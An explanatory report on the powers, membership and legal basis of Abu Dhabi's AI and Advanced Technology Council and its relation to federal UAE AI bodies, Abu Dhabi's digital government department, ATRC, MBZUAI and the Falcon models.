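# Abu Dhabi's AI council (AIATC) and the other AI institutions of the United Arab Emirates

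## What is the AIATC, and what power does it have?

The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC) is the top body for AI policy in Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates that form the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Ruler of Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, created it in January 2024 to direct the emirate's research, infrastructure and investment in AI. Each of its eleven members also holds a senior post in a ministry, a government department, a state fund or a technology company.

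The AIATC is part of Abu Dhabi's government, not the UAE's federal government. The federal government has its own minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, an AI strategy that runs to 2031, and an AI and Data Authority that it announced in June 2026. Because Sheikh Mohamed is also President of the UAE, his council can look like a national body. Its legal powers depend on what the constitution allows a single emirate to do.

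### The federation and the emirates

Article 1 of the constitution lists the UAE's seven member emirates: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ras Al Khaimah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain and Fujairah. Each has a hereditary ruler and its own government. Under Article 3, each emirate is sovereign on its own territory in every matter that the constitution does not place under federal jurisdiction, according to the translation published by the Constitute Project as *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*.

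Article 120 gives the federation sole power to make and administer laws in fields such as foreign affairs, defence, currency, education and telephone services. Article 121 gives it sole power to legislate in other fields, but the emirates may carry out those laws. These fields include labour relations, banks, insurance, extradition and the major criminal statutes, according to the amended text in ACE Project's *Constitutional Amendment No (1) of 2003* (2003). Article 122 leaves everything else to the emirates, as White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker UAE* also explains. Under Article 151, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting emirate law.

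Neither list in the 1971 text mentions artificial intelligence, so Abu Dhabi appears to be free to pay for AI research, invest in AI companies and use AI in its own offices without federal permission. It cannot write its own criminal code for the misuse of AI. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Laws/Legislation in Abu Dhabi* describes the same division of powers, with labour, residency, civil transactions and criminal law under federal control.

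The two levels overlap because the same people hold top positions in both. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council (Article 46) and elect a President from among themselves for a five-year term (Articles 51 and 52). The President appoints the Prime Minister with the Supreme Council's consent (Article 54). No article reserves either office for a particular emirate, but by custom the Ruler of Abu Dhabi has been President since 1971 and the premiership has stayed with Dubai's ruling family. The current Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is Dubai's Ruler. Article 49 gives the custom some constitutional support, because any decision of substance needs five votes in the Supreme Council, including those of both Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The smaller emirates therefore cannot outvote either of them.

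Both men therefore sign laws in two capacities, and official announcements normally specify which one applies. When Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid issued a law on Dubai's legislation committee in October 2024, Aletihad's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues Law on Supreme Legislation Committee in Dubai* (2024) first said that he acted as Ruler of Dubai, then gave his federal titles. The announcement of the AIATC likewise opens by saying that Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed acted "in his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi". Readers abroad easily miss the phrase. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, an entry in a database of technology policy, attributes the law to the President and classes it as a national measure of the central government. It is in fact an emirate law, so it gives the council no authority in Dubai or Sharjah.

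### The founding law and the council's tasks

Sheikh Mohamed issued the law on 22 January 2024, together with a resolution naming the first members. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's official press service, the council is responsible for "developing and implementing policies and strategies" on research, infrastructure and investment in AI and advanced technology. It is also supposed to draw up research plans with local and foreign partners. Abu Dhabi depends largely on oil and gas, and the Media Office presents the council as part of preparing for an economy after them.

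Digital Policy Alert has the fullest list of the AIATC's tasks. The council is to make plans for financing and research, identify investment priorities and ways to fund research and development, carry out its own projects, and develop the digital infrastructure they need. On this description, the AIATC does more than advise, because it can launch a research programme itself rather than recommend one to a minister.

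The legal basis for the council's power is harder to establish. Abu Dhabi publishes its laws in an Official Gazette, but a search of it does not find the AIATC's law, so any account of the council's mandate rests on announcements. By contrast, Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2023), the issue of 31 October, devotes some thirty pages to a law on the organisation of the Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority, the emirate's audit body. Even the number of the AIATC's law is uncertain, because the official announcements don't include one and the Directors' Institute, a training company, gives it as Law No. 3 of 2024.

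Several things that a founding law would normally settle are therefore unknown. The announcements give no budget or staff numbers and mention no penalties for officials or companies. They also do not explain how the council takes decisions, or whether an Abu Dhabi department must obey a decision it disagrees with. According to Aletihad, the Dubai law of October 2024 covers both how the legislation committee operates and what obligations government entities have to it. The AIATC's law may well have equivalent clauses, which would be its most important part, but outsiders cannot read them.

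### The members

The council began with six members and now has eleven. Sheikh Mohamed enlarged it twice in 2025, each time by a resolution that "reconstituted" it and kept all existing members. The table gives each member's main other post as of 2025, mostly from Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (2025).

| Member | Joined | Main other office |
|---|---|---|
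| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan (chair) | January 2024 | Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi |
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan (vice-chair) | January 2024 | Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi and chairman of its Executive Council |
| Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak (secretary general) | January 2024 | Chief executive of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund |
| Jassem Mohamed Bu Ataba Al Zaabi | January 2024 | Chair of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance |
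| Faisal Abdulaziz Al Bannai | January 2024 | Secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), which oversees Abu Dhabi's public technology research |
| Peng Xiao | January 2024 | Chief executive of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company |
| Ahmed Mubarak bin Nawi Al Mazrouei | February 2025 | Chairman of the Abu Dhabi Executive Office |
| Sultan Ahmed Al Jaber | February 2025 | Federal Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology |
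| Mohamed Hassan Al Suwaidi | February 2025 | Federal Minister of Investment; also chief executive of ADQ, an Abu Dhabi state holding company |
| Humaid Obaid Abushibs | Later in 2025 | President of the UAE Accountability Authority, the federal audit body |
| Ahmed Tamim Hisham Al Kuttab | Later in 2025 | Chairman of the Department of Government Enablement (DGE), which runs Abu Dhabi's digital government |

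The six original members already had the power to do most of what the council's announced mandate requires. Two belong to the ruling family, and the vice-chair also heads the Executive Council, which is in effect the emirate's cabinet. The other four controlled a large fund, the emirate's budget, its public research body and its best-known AI company. Middle East AI News wrote in *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) that the new body "arguably" moved technology policy closer to the Ruler and the Executive Council. The word "arguably" seems too cautious given the positions these members held.

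The first enlargement brought the council to nine members. Akin Gump's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025) dates it to 12 February 2025. Two of the new members were serving federal ministers, one for industry and one for investment. The AIATC remained an Abu Dhabi body, but since then its members have included the federal ministers whose cooperation Abu Dhabi needs for some decisions on those subjects. Al Olama, the federal minister for AI, did not get a seat. Al Mazrouei, the third new member, brought in the Abu Dhabi Executive Office, which matters for lawmaking in the emirate, as the last part of this section explains.

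The second enlargement added an auditor, Abushibs, and the head of digital government, Al Kuttab, to the council. At the time, the Abu Dhabi Media Office linked the council's work to the Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025–2027, a plan to make the emirate "the world's first fully AI-native government by 2027". Al Kuttab's department is responsible for much of that plan, so his appointment is unsurprising, and Middle East AI News thought the whole change was probably meant to align the council more closely with the strategy. The choice of Abushibs is less obvious, but may reflect the amount of public money involved. The Media Office gave no reason for either appointment. The same resolution names Al Mubarak as secretary general, a title that did not appear in the two earlier membership announcements. This suggests that the council has some permanent administration, though its size is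 unknown.

### The meeting of 6 October 2026

The council is rarely seen at work in public, so the account of its meeting on 6 October 2026 is valuable. The newspaper Al Bayan published the Arabic report, supplied by the state news agency WAM, as *بحضور خالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoon presided and all eleven members attended, as did Saif Saeed Ghobash, the secretary general of the Executive Council.

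At the meeting, members reviewed developments at the UAE–US AI campus (a data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi) and the effort to build up AI research and innovation in the emirate. They discussed how to train specialists and attract them from elsewhere, and how to support the development of open-source AI models. They also considered the government's progress towards running entirely on AI by 2027. Sheikh Tahnoon said that Abu Dhabi aims to help develop AI as well as adopt it, and that investment, research and international partnerships should build a scientific base in the emirate.

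Al Bayan reported no decisions, sums of money, new rules or instructions to departments. It said that the council "reviewed" its agenda. Official reports of such meetings are usually bland, so the members may still have made decisions. Al Bayan ended its report by describing the council in stronger terms than those used in 2024, as "the highest authority in Abu Dhabi" for projects, investment and research in AI and advanced technology. It said the council sets policies and strategies, and determines the frameworks and priorities for investment and for research and development.

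That sentence is the clearest official statement of the council's rank. It puts the AIATC above other Abu Dhabi bodies in this field, but a description in a news report cannot by itself create a legal power. It also covers only projects, investment and research, which the state and its partners undertake, and does not obviously extend to how a private hospital or bank uses AI.

### Steering or regulating?

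Governments tend to use two kinds of body for a technology like AI. A steering council sets the state's own goals, decides how to spend its money, and divides the work among its agencies. A regulator licenses and inspects those outside the state, and can fine them or stop their work when they break a rule. The same institution can do both jobs, but regulating needs a legal basis that the people under it can read and, if necessary, contest.

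There is plenty of evidence that the council has a steering role. UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that the council announced on 11 March 2024, seven weeks after its creation, that it was setting up MGX, a technology investment company with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. The tasks on the announced list and every item on the October 2026 agenda are also steering.

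The evidence for the other reading is mainly one word, "regulating". When the Abu Dhabi Media Office announced the February 2025 enlargement, it wrote that the council had been "regulating, implementing, and developing policies and strategies" since its foundation, and it used similar language later that year. Taken literally, the phrase is odd, because one regulates companies or conduct, not policies. The wording may come from translation. The Arabic *tanzim* means both "regulation" and "organisation", and the report of the October meeting uses a related word to describe the frameworks for investment and research. "Organising" would fit both contexts at least as well.

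None of these announcements mentions an AIATC licence, inspection, fine or complaints procedure, and none tells companies to register with the council. The council also has no general AI law to enforce. Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, a law firm's analysis of the 2026 reform, finds that the rules on AI are scattered through existing legislation rather than set out in a standalone federal law, and that federal, emirate, sectoral and free-zone regulators enforce them. (Free zones are business districts, some of which have their own legal regimes.) An undisclosed clause in the founding law could still give the AIATC regulatory powers, but it would be strange for a regulator to leave the firms it regulates unaware of such powers for almost three years.

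Even the power to make rules seems to lie outside the AIATC. Chambers' *Enhancing Local Legislative Governance* describes a 2024 circular in which the Abu Dhabi Executive Office told all government authorities in the emirate to request permission before they start drafting a local law. The AIATC would need this permission too, unless its own law exempts it. This may be a small obstacle in practice, because Al Mazrouei, who chairs the Executive Office, has sat on the AIATC since February 2025, and the AIATC's vice-chair heads the Executive Council.

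The council's power probably comes mainly from the other offices its members hold, although this is an inference from who holds which office, and no published text establishes it. The council may not need a legal power to bind the Department of Finance if the department's chair has just agreed to the plan. The heads of Mubadala, ATRC, G42 and the DGE can likewise carry out the council's conclusions under the authority they already have. Those decisions would affect a company that wants public money, a government contract or a place in a state-backed data centre, even if the AIATC never gave it an order. The council's own influence is hard to measure, because its members also meet in other settings and might have made many of the same decisions without it.

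## What do the federal AI bodies do, and where do they meet the AIATC?

The federal government had an AI strategy and an AI minister more than six years before Abu Dhabi created the AIATC. The federal AI bodies deal mostly with how ministries and other federal agencies use AI, and in 2026 the Cabinet reorganised them to speed up that work. Abu Dhabi runs a similar programme for its own departments, under different officials and a different law.

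### The 2031 Strategy

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the Prime Minister, launched the UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in October 2017. It was part of a long-term development plan, UAE Centennial 2071, and aimed to improve government performance through investment in AI, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). This first version had five themes, including the creation of an AI council, according to The National's *UAE Cabinet forms Artificial Intelligence Council*. The Cabinet approved a fuller version in 2019.

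That version, the UAE government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, has eight objectives, according to the OECD's database of AI policies. The first three are about business: to build the country's reputation as a destination for AI, to use AI to make priority industries more competitive, and to develop a "fertile ecosystem" for the technology. The fourth is to adopt AI across government services. The next three are to attract and train talent, to bring leading researchers to work with industry, and to provide the data and infrastructure that would make the UAE a test bed. Only the eighth, "strong governance and effective regulation", is about controlling the technology. The National reported in 2019 that the first phase covered fields such as healthcare, cyber security, transport and tourism.

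The economic target is AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in additional growth, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' analysis, *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). Measuring progress towards it would require estimating how much the economy would have grown without AI, so the figure is more useful as a statement of ambition than as a test of the strategy.

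In March 2018 the Cabinet formed the UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence to oversee AI in government departments and education. The council had ten members, including representatives of every emirate, and Omar Sultan Al Olama chaired it. Its tasks were to work out where the government could use AI, what infrastructure that would need and how schools and universities might use the technology. In its account of the 2019 strategy, the business magazine International Finance mentions an Emirates Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transactions, which was probably the same council under a later name.

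### Al Olama's office before 2026

Al Olama became Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in October 2017 and was 27 when he became chair of the council. The UAE government describes him as the world's first AI minister. In 2020 his portfolio grew to include the digital economy and remote work.

He could propose policy, promote the UAE abroad and, through the council, bring together officials from all seven emirates. But his office was not responsible for digital government or data, both of which matter greatly for AI in government. The Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA) ran digital government, and the federal government assigned data to a separate Data Office, which Morgan Lewis says never became fully operational.

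The federal government's main ethical text from this period, *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, shows the limits of the role. It aims to protect privacy and ensure that people use AI responsibly, but the law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as a non-binding set of twelve principles, issued in June 2024. A ministry or company that ignored it would therefore face legal consequences only if it also broke some other law.

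### The federal agentic AI plan

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026, according to GovCon Exec, a trade publication. The larger changes began that April.

The Ministerial Development Council, chaired by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, changed its name to the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. It oversees the performance of federal bodies and reviews their policies and legislation. Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government* argued that the renaming gave the AI programme "direct executive authority" at the top of government. The new name did not by itself create a new power, but it put AI explicitly on the agenda of a council that already supervised the ministries. Sheikh Mansour is a Vice President of the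 UAE and a brother of both the President and Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs the AIATC.

Also in April, the Cabinet announced a plan to move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement) within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* names Sheikh Mansour as the plan's overseer and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, as chairman of the taskforce responsible for carrying it out. Although the announcement refers to "UAE Government sectors", it describes a rollout only across ministries and federal entities, not emirate governments.

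In May the Cabinet approved a framework under which each ministry or agency forms a team led by its own minister or head, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The Cabinet also approved a first list of services to convert and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. The first agents, for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support, appeared the same month (The National, 2026). In June the Cabinet gave every federal entity 90 days to choose, design and start implementing an agentic service.

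None of these announcements explains how the government will count the 50%. Half of all services could be very different from half of all transactions, since a few common services, such as visa renewals, probably account for much of the volume. The teams in each ministry also set their own targets and indicators, so ministers help set the standards they will be judged against. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid said that the government would assess ministers on their ability to adopt the change, their speed, and their understanding of the technology. He did not mention how often the agents make mistakes or how people could challenge their decisions. These criteria reward ministers for deploying agents early, even if a slower rollout would produce better ones.

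### The AI and Data Authority

On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid approved the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, with Al Olama as chairman. It reports directly to the Cabinet and takes over the work of three bodies:

- Al Olama's own Office of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications
- the digital government sector of the TDRA, which continues as the telecoms regulator
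- the UAE Data Office

The merger removes the main weakness of Al Olama's earlier position by putting digital government and data in the same organisation as AI. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, the Authority leads the national AI strategy, proposes policies and legislation, runs national data platforms, and manages the quality and sharing of government data across federal entities. It also sets standards for data, AI and government services.

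The Authority is to ensure "alignment and integration" between federal and emirate digital projects, but it ensures compliance with its standards only across federal entities. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid called it "the single national body" for data, AI and digital government in the UAE, which describes its policy role much better than its enforcement powers. Under the announced terms, Al Olama can ask Abu Dhabi to align a project with a federal one, but has no stated power to require it.

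A founding decree might settle the matter, but searches in English and Arabic found none for the AI and Data Authority almost six months after its announcement. Federal bodies normally have one. For example, the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Establishing and Regulating the National Media Authority* (2025) appeared in the federal Official Gazette on 30 September 2025, the day it was issued. A decree for the AI and Data Authority may exist, but what is publicly known about its powers still comes from a press release. Al Tamimi & Company noted that the Authority's importance depends on whether it can make rules, supervise and enforce, and on how it will work with emirate and free-zone regulators.

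For businesses, the Authority's most immediate test is the federal law on personal data. The law came into force in January 2022, but when the Authority was announced, the government had still not issued the regulations needed to apply it. The law firm Morgan Lewis also found that no regulator had a clear mandate to enforce it against private companies. The firm expects the Authority to issue the regulations and enforce the law, but warns that AI and digital government could take priority at first.

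Later reports show more activity in the wider federal programme than in the Authority itself. In August a parliamentary committee reported that the UAE had no clear national framework for using AI tools in official statistics, according to Emarat Al Youm's *لحماية البيانات.. لجنة برلمانية توصي بإطار وطني موحد للحوكمة الرقمية* (2026). It recommended a unified national framework for digital governance, which is close to what the Authority is supposed to provide. In late November seventeen partners joined the government's AI programme, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). Sheikh Hamdan, who oversaw the expansion, is Dubai's Crown Prince, a federal Deputy Prime Minister and the Minister of Defence.

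### Abu Dhabi's AI-native government

Abu Dhabi aims to have a "fully AI-native" government by 2027. This goal is broader than the federal one and has an earlier deadline, but "AI-native" is no easier to measure than the federal 50% target. The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) is responsible for much of the work.

Shortly before the GITEX technology fair in Dubai, Rasheed (2026) reported in *Abu Dhabi to showcase more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026* that Abu Dhabi had more than 80 AI projects under way. Abu Dhabi Customs uses AI to pick out shipments that need closer inspection, and an AI service guides entrepreneurs through starting a business. Wesam Lootah, who heads digital government at DGE, told Rasheed that the department provides shared tools so that entities do not have to rebuild what others have already made. The federal plan also encourages entities to reuse systems,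 but it relies on a separate team in each ministry.

DGE's legal position is much clearer than that of the AIATC or the federal Authority, because the Abu Dhabi Government published DGE's founding law, Law No. 14 of 2023, in the Official Gazette. The law defines "digital affairs" to include artificial intelligence in government entities. Under Article 5, DGE regulates digital affairs through policies, standards and circulars, and assesses whether Abu Dhabi's entities comply. Article 9 lets it review their digital projects. Article 18 provides for DGE employees with inspection powers, and Article 19 allows fines of up to AED 10 million for breaking the law or the rules made under it. The Executive Council can exempt any government entity from the rules (Article 14) and can change DGE's powers (Article 13).

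DGE therefore holds regulatory powers that no public document gives to the AIATC, at least for AI inside Abu Dhabi's government. The law dates from September 2023, four months before the AIATC existed, so it does not mention the council. DGE sends its reports to the Abu Dhabi Executive Office and submits its general policies to the Executive Council. DGE's link to the AIATC is that its chairman, Ahmed Al Kuttab, is a member.

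Abu Dhabi also makes its own agreements with foreign AI companies. On 2 November 2026 Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the AIATC's vice-chair, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Abu Dhabi and OpenAI then signed agreements on government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) cites a senior Abu Dhabi official who said the partnership had begun early in the year. DGE plans to make AI agents part of the workforce.

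### An example: two procurement agents

The table applies the announced federal arrangements and the DGE law to two hypothetical AI agents, one adopted by a federal ministry and the other by an Abu Dhabi department. Each agent reads suppliers' bids and recommends a winner. The case is realistic because procurement was among the first uses of the federal agents, and DGE is about to launch an AI procurement platform.

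| | Federal ministry | Abu Dhabi department |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 2031 Strategy and the federal agentic AI plan | Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025–2027 |
| Who runs the project | A team under the minister | The department, possibly with shared DGE tools |
| Who sets the standards | The Cabinet and the AI and Data Authority | DGE, with the Executive Council approving procurement rules |
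| Who checks the agent | Al Gergawi's taskforce and the Authority, with Sheikh Mansour overseeing the plan | DGE |
| Known sanction | A poor assessment for the minister | A fine of up to AED 10 million under the DGE law |

It is unclear who makes the final decision on the federal side. The Cabinet set up the taskforce in April to get agents into use quickly, and in June it made the Authority responsible for standards. If the Authority found the ministry's agent unreliable but the taskforce wanted it running before the deadline, the dispute would presumably go to Sheikh Mansour or the Cabinet, though no published rule confirms this.

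Abu Dhabi's sanction is also less certain than it looks in the table. Article 19 applies to "whoever violates" the law, which could mean an official or a supplier as well as a department. DGE also seems very unlikely to fine a powerful department without the Executive Council's agreement.

Exchanging data between the two systems is harder. For example, the Abu Dhabi agent might need a federal record to check whether a bidder has paid its taxes. In April the Cabinet approved a data-sharing policy that covers federal and local entities, with the aim of collecting information once and reusing it securely. But under Article 9 of the DGE law, DGE approves electronic connections between Abu Dhabi's entities and outside bodies. Both governments would need to agree to the link, and neither has published a procedure for handling disagreements.

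### Contacts between the two levels

Al Olama has no seat on the AIATC, although he seems the obvious person to connect the federal and Abu Dhabi programmes. Its members do include the federal ministers for industry (Sultan Al Jaber) and investment (Mohamed Al Suwaidi) and the head of the federal audit body. This choice makes sense if the AIATC is mainly concerned with money and industrial projects. Al Olama would have been more useful on a council meant to coordinate standards for government AI.

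He does meet some AIATC members elsewhere. On 12 October 2026 he and Sheikh Hamdan attended a meeting of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC). Its secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, who sits on the AIATC, also attended. Al Bayan reported that they heard a presentation on TacticaAI, a company whose software combines data from many sources and recommends decisions in defence, security, crisis management and the running of cities. TacticaAI builds on technology from ATRC's research institute. Al Bayan linked the meeting to the goals of the 2031 Strategy.

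The meeting shows that Abu Dhabi's research bodies present their work to federal leaders as a contribution to the federal strategy. It is weaker evidence of coordination on AI policy. Sheikh Hamdan brought the director of his defence minister's office, so he may have come chiefly as a potential customer. The report mentions no joint standards or projects, and it gives Al Olama's old ministerial title without mentioning the Authority he had chaired since June.

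Members of the AIATC also sit together on federal bodies that have little to do with AI, which gives them plenty of chances to settle problems informally. At the meeting where it launched the agentic AI plan, the Cabinet renewed a committee on free trade negotiations that includes Al Jaber, Al Suwaidi and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the AIATC's secretary general. It also renewed the board of the Emirates Development Bank, with Al Jaber as chairman and Al Kuttab as a member.

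### Division of labour or managed overlap?

These arrangements could be a deliberate division of labour. The federal government sets national policy and changes how its own ministries work, DGE does the same for Abu Dhabi's departments, and the AIATC directs the emirate's research and investment. The evidence supports this reading well for AI inside government. The Authority's power over compliance covers only federal entities and DGE's powers cover only Abu Dhabi's, which also fits the constitution's division between the federal and emirate levels.

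This reading fits research, talent and infrastructure less well. All three are in the 2031 Strategy and were on the AIATC's agenda in October 2026. The federal government and Abu Dhabi want to attract the same specialists and build the same research base. Abu Dhabi has large state funds and its own research council, so it can often act on these federal objectives without waiting for the Authority. The two mandates overlap here, and personal ties are probably the main reason they stay compatible.

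Formal coordination has not grown to match. The AI council of 2018 gave every emirate a representative, but it was not one of the three bodies the Authority replaced. It is unclear from the June announcement what happened to the council or whether the emirates have seats at the Authority. Informal ties work well for Abu Dhabi, whose senior officials already sit in federal bodies and whose ruling family includes both the President and the overseer of the agentic AI plan. They may work less well for a smaller emirate such as Ajman or Fujairah.

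A planned federal law on AI in health could bring more clarity. The Cabinet approved its drafting in May 2026, and it is meant to cover the licensing and use of AI health systems, legal liability and "federal-local coordination mechanisms". Abu Dhabi's Department of Health is already developing an app that combines medical records with data from wearable devices and interprets the results. If the law applies to such an app, it will have to specify whether a federal body or the department approves it.

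## How are ATRC, the Falcon models and MBZUAI connected to the AIATC?

Two Abu Dhabi institutes make the UAE's best-known AI models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes Falcon, and the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), makes K2. Both institutes legally belong to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, although they are often presented as national institutions. MBZUAI (2026) described its latest K2 models as the work of "national institutions", and in November 2026 Al Bayan ran a state news agency report on how Emirati research strengthens national AI capabilities. The institutes' parent bodies, the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) and MBZUAI, are older than the AIATC.

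### The founding laws

Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, then the Ruler of Abu Dhabi, founded MBZUAI on 8 September 2019 through Law No. 25 of that year. Under Article 4, the university exists to support research, create knowledge, and promote the transfer and use of AI. It can also advise outside bodies and earn money from its inventions. MBZUAI is now training the 80,000 federal employees in the agentic AI programme through a partnership with a federal agency, but it remains an Abu Dhabi body.

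The law makes MBZUAI a separate legal entity affiliated to Abu Dhabi's Executive Council. The council's chairman appoints the university's trustees for renewable three-year terms and, on their recommendation, its president. The trustees approve strategy and research policy, which must follow both emirate and federal policy, but the budget needs the Executive Council's approval. Article 8 lists the university's sources of money, which include an annual appropriation from the Abu Dhabi government, fees, investment returns, donations and outside research grants. It does not list a federal appropriation.

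ATRC, which oversees TII, has a similar position. Sheikh Khalifa founded it through Law No. 14 of 2020 as an independent legal entity affiliated with the Executive Council, according to ASPIRE's *Khalifa bin Zayed issues law establishing Advanced Technology Research*. The Executive Council's chairman appoints the board that oversees ATRC's operations. ASPIRE's *Mohamed bin Zayed establishes ATRC’s board* names Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, now the AIATC's vice-chair, as the board's first chairman. EDGE's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai Appointed as Secretary General* (2020) dates Al Bannai's appointment as ATRC's secretary general to May 2020, when he was also running EDGE, a state-owned defence group.

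ATRC divides its work among three organisations. TII does applied research and develops technology, including the Falcon models. ASPIRE manages research programmes. It works with industry and government to define problems, then funds outside researchers or runs international competitions to solve them. VentureOne turns research into companies, and Computer Weekly's *TII’s Falcon-H1 Arabic sets global standard for Arabic AI* describes it as ATRC's incubator for start-ups. TacticaAI, whose software Al Olama saw at ATRC in October 2026, is a company based on TII's technology.

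### Formal authority and shared members

No public document gives the AIATC formal authority over ATRC or MBZUAI. The laws that founded those two bodies predate the AIATC, which was created in 2024. The AIATC's own law is not public and may give it that authority.

In October 2019, Abu Dhabi created a Research and Development Authority to set research priorities and fund projects. The published law affiliated the Authority to the Department of Education and Knowledge and required it to report to the department every six months. No similar affiliation or reporting requirement is known to link ATRC or MBZUAI to the AIATC.

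The known links are between people:

| AIATC member | Connection to ATRC or MBZUAI |
|---|---|
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed (vice-chair) | As chairman of the Executive Council, appoints ATRC's board and MBZUAI's trustees and president |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak (secretary general) | Chairs MBZUAI's trustees |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Secretary general of ATRC |
| Sultan Al Jaber | First chairman of MBZUAI's trustees, in 2019 |
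| Peng Xiao | One of MBZUAI's first trustees |

Sheikh Khaled's position matters most because it comes with legal powers. If the AIATC wanted MBZUAI to build a particular model, he could take the plan to the Executive Council, which can give the university new tasks under Article 4 of its law and must approve its budget. If the Council assigned the work, MBZUAI would have to do it, but the instruction would legally come from the Council.

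Another connection is through the Abu Dhabi Executive Office, whose chairman, Ahmed Al Mazrouei, is also a member of the AIATC. A 2019 resolution made the office responsible for supervising how government entities spend their budgets and checking that they carry out the emirate's plans.

The AIATC is probably more closely linked to ATRC than to MBZUAI. Al Bannai is ATRC's senior official and can presumably start work on what the AIATC has agreed. Al Mubarak chairs MBZUAI's board, but Law No. 25 gives the daily running of the university to its president. The first trustees also included foreign academics with no evident role in Abu Dhabi's government, such as the roboticist Daniela Rus and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. A university that wants to recruit researchers from abroad has good reason to keep some distance from a government council.

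### Falcon

TII became internationally known in 2023 with two large language models, Falcon 40B and Falcon 180B, named for their size in billions of parameters (the values a model learns during training). Both topped the US company Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models, according to the Department of Government Enablement's *ATRC x TAMM*. In November 2023, ATRC launched a company called AI71 to build on Falcon, and Abu Dhabi's government services platform, TAMM, agreed to pilot the models.

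TII then moved towards smaller models. In May 2025 it released Falcon Arabic and Falcon H1, which needs less computing power and technical expertise than most advanced systems. "We're proud to finally bring Arabic to Falcon," Al Bannai said, according to The New Arab's *UAE unveils new Arabic-language AI model, expands Falcon project*. TII had promoted Falcon as an Emirati achievement for two years before it released a version designed for Arabic.

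Falcon-H1 Arabic followed in January 2026, in versions with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. It combines a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a method called Mamba. A transformer compares each word with all the words before it, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Mamba keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows much more slowly as texts get longer. TII trained the models on formal Arabic, regional dialects and cultural material, according to its *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size*. In *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*, TII reports the best results at each size on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a collection of Arabic tests. TII ran these tests with different software from the leaderboard's, but says that this usually changed the scores by less than a point.

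In October 2026 TII released three specialised models. Falcon-ASR, with 1.6 billion parameters, turns speech into text in formal Arabic, Emirati Arabic and four European languages. Falcon OCR Arabic extracts text, tables and formulas from images of documents. Falcon-Emirati is a language model with 7 billion parameters for the Emirati dialect. Al Bayan reported that TII built it by training Falcon-H1 Arabic on original Emirati content, formal Arabic texts about Emirati culture, and synthetic data based on linguistic resources for the dialect. TII probably needed the synthetic data because people rarely write in the dialect.

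TII tested Falcon-Emirati on *Alyah*, a benchmark that its own researchers had published in January (Alkaabi, Alzubaidi, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2026). They collected 1,173 items by hand from native speakers and made each into a question with four possible answers. They used language models to write the wrong answers, then checked that these were plausible. More than half of the questions test the dialect itself. The rest cover subjects such as etiquette, heritage, figurative language and poetry.

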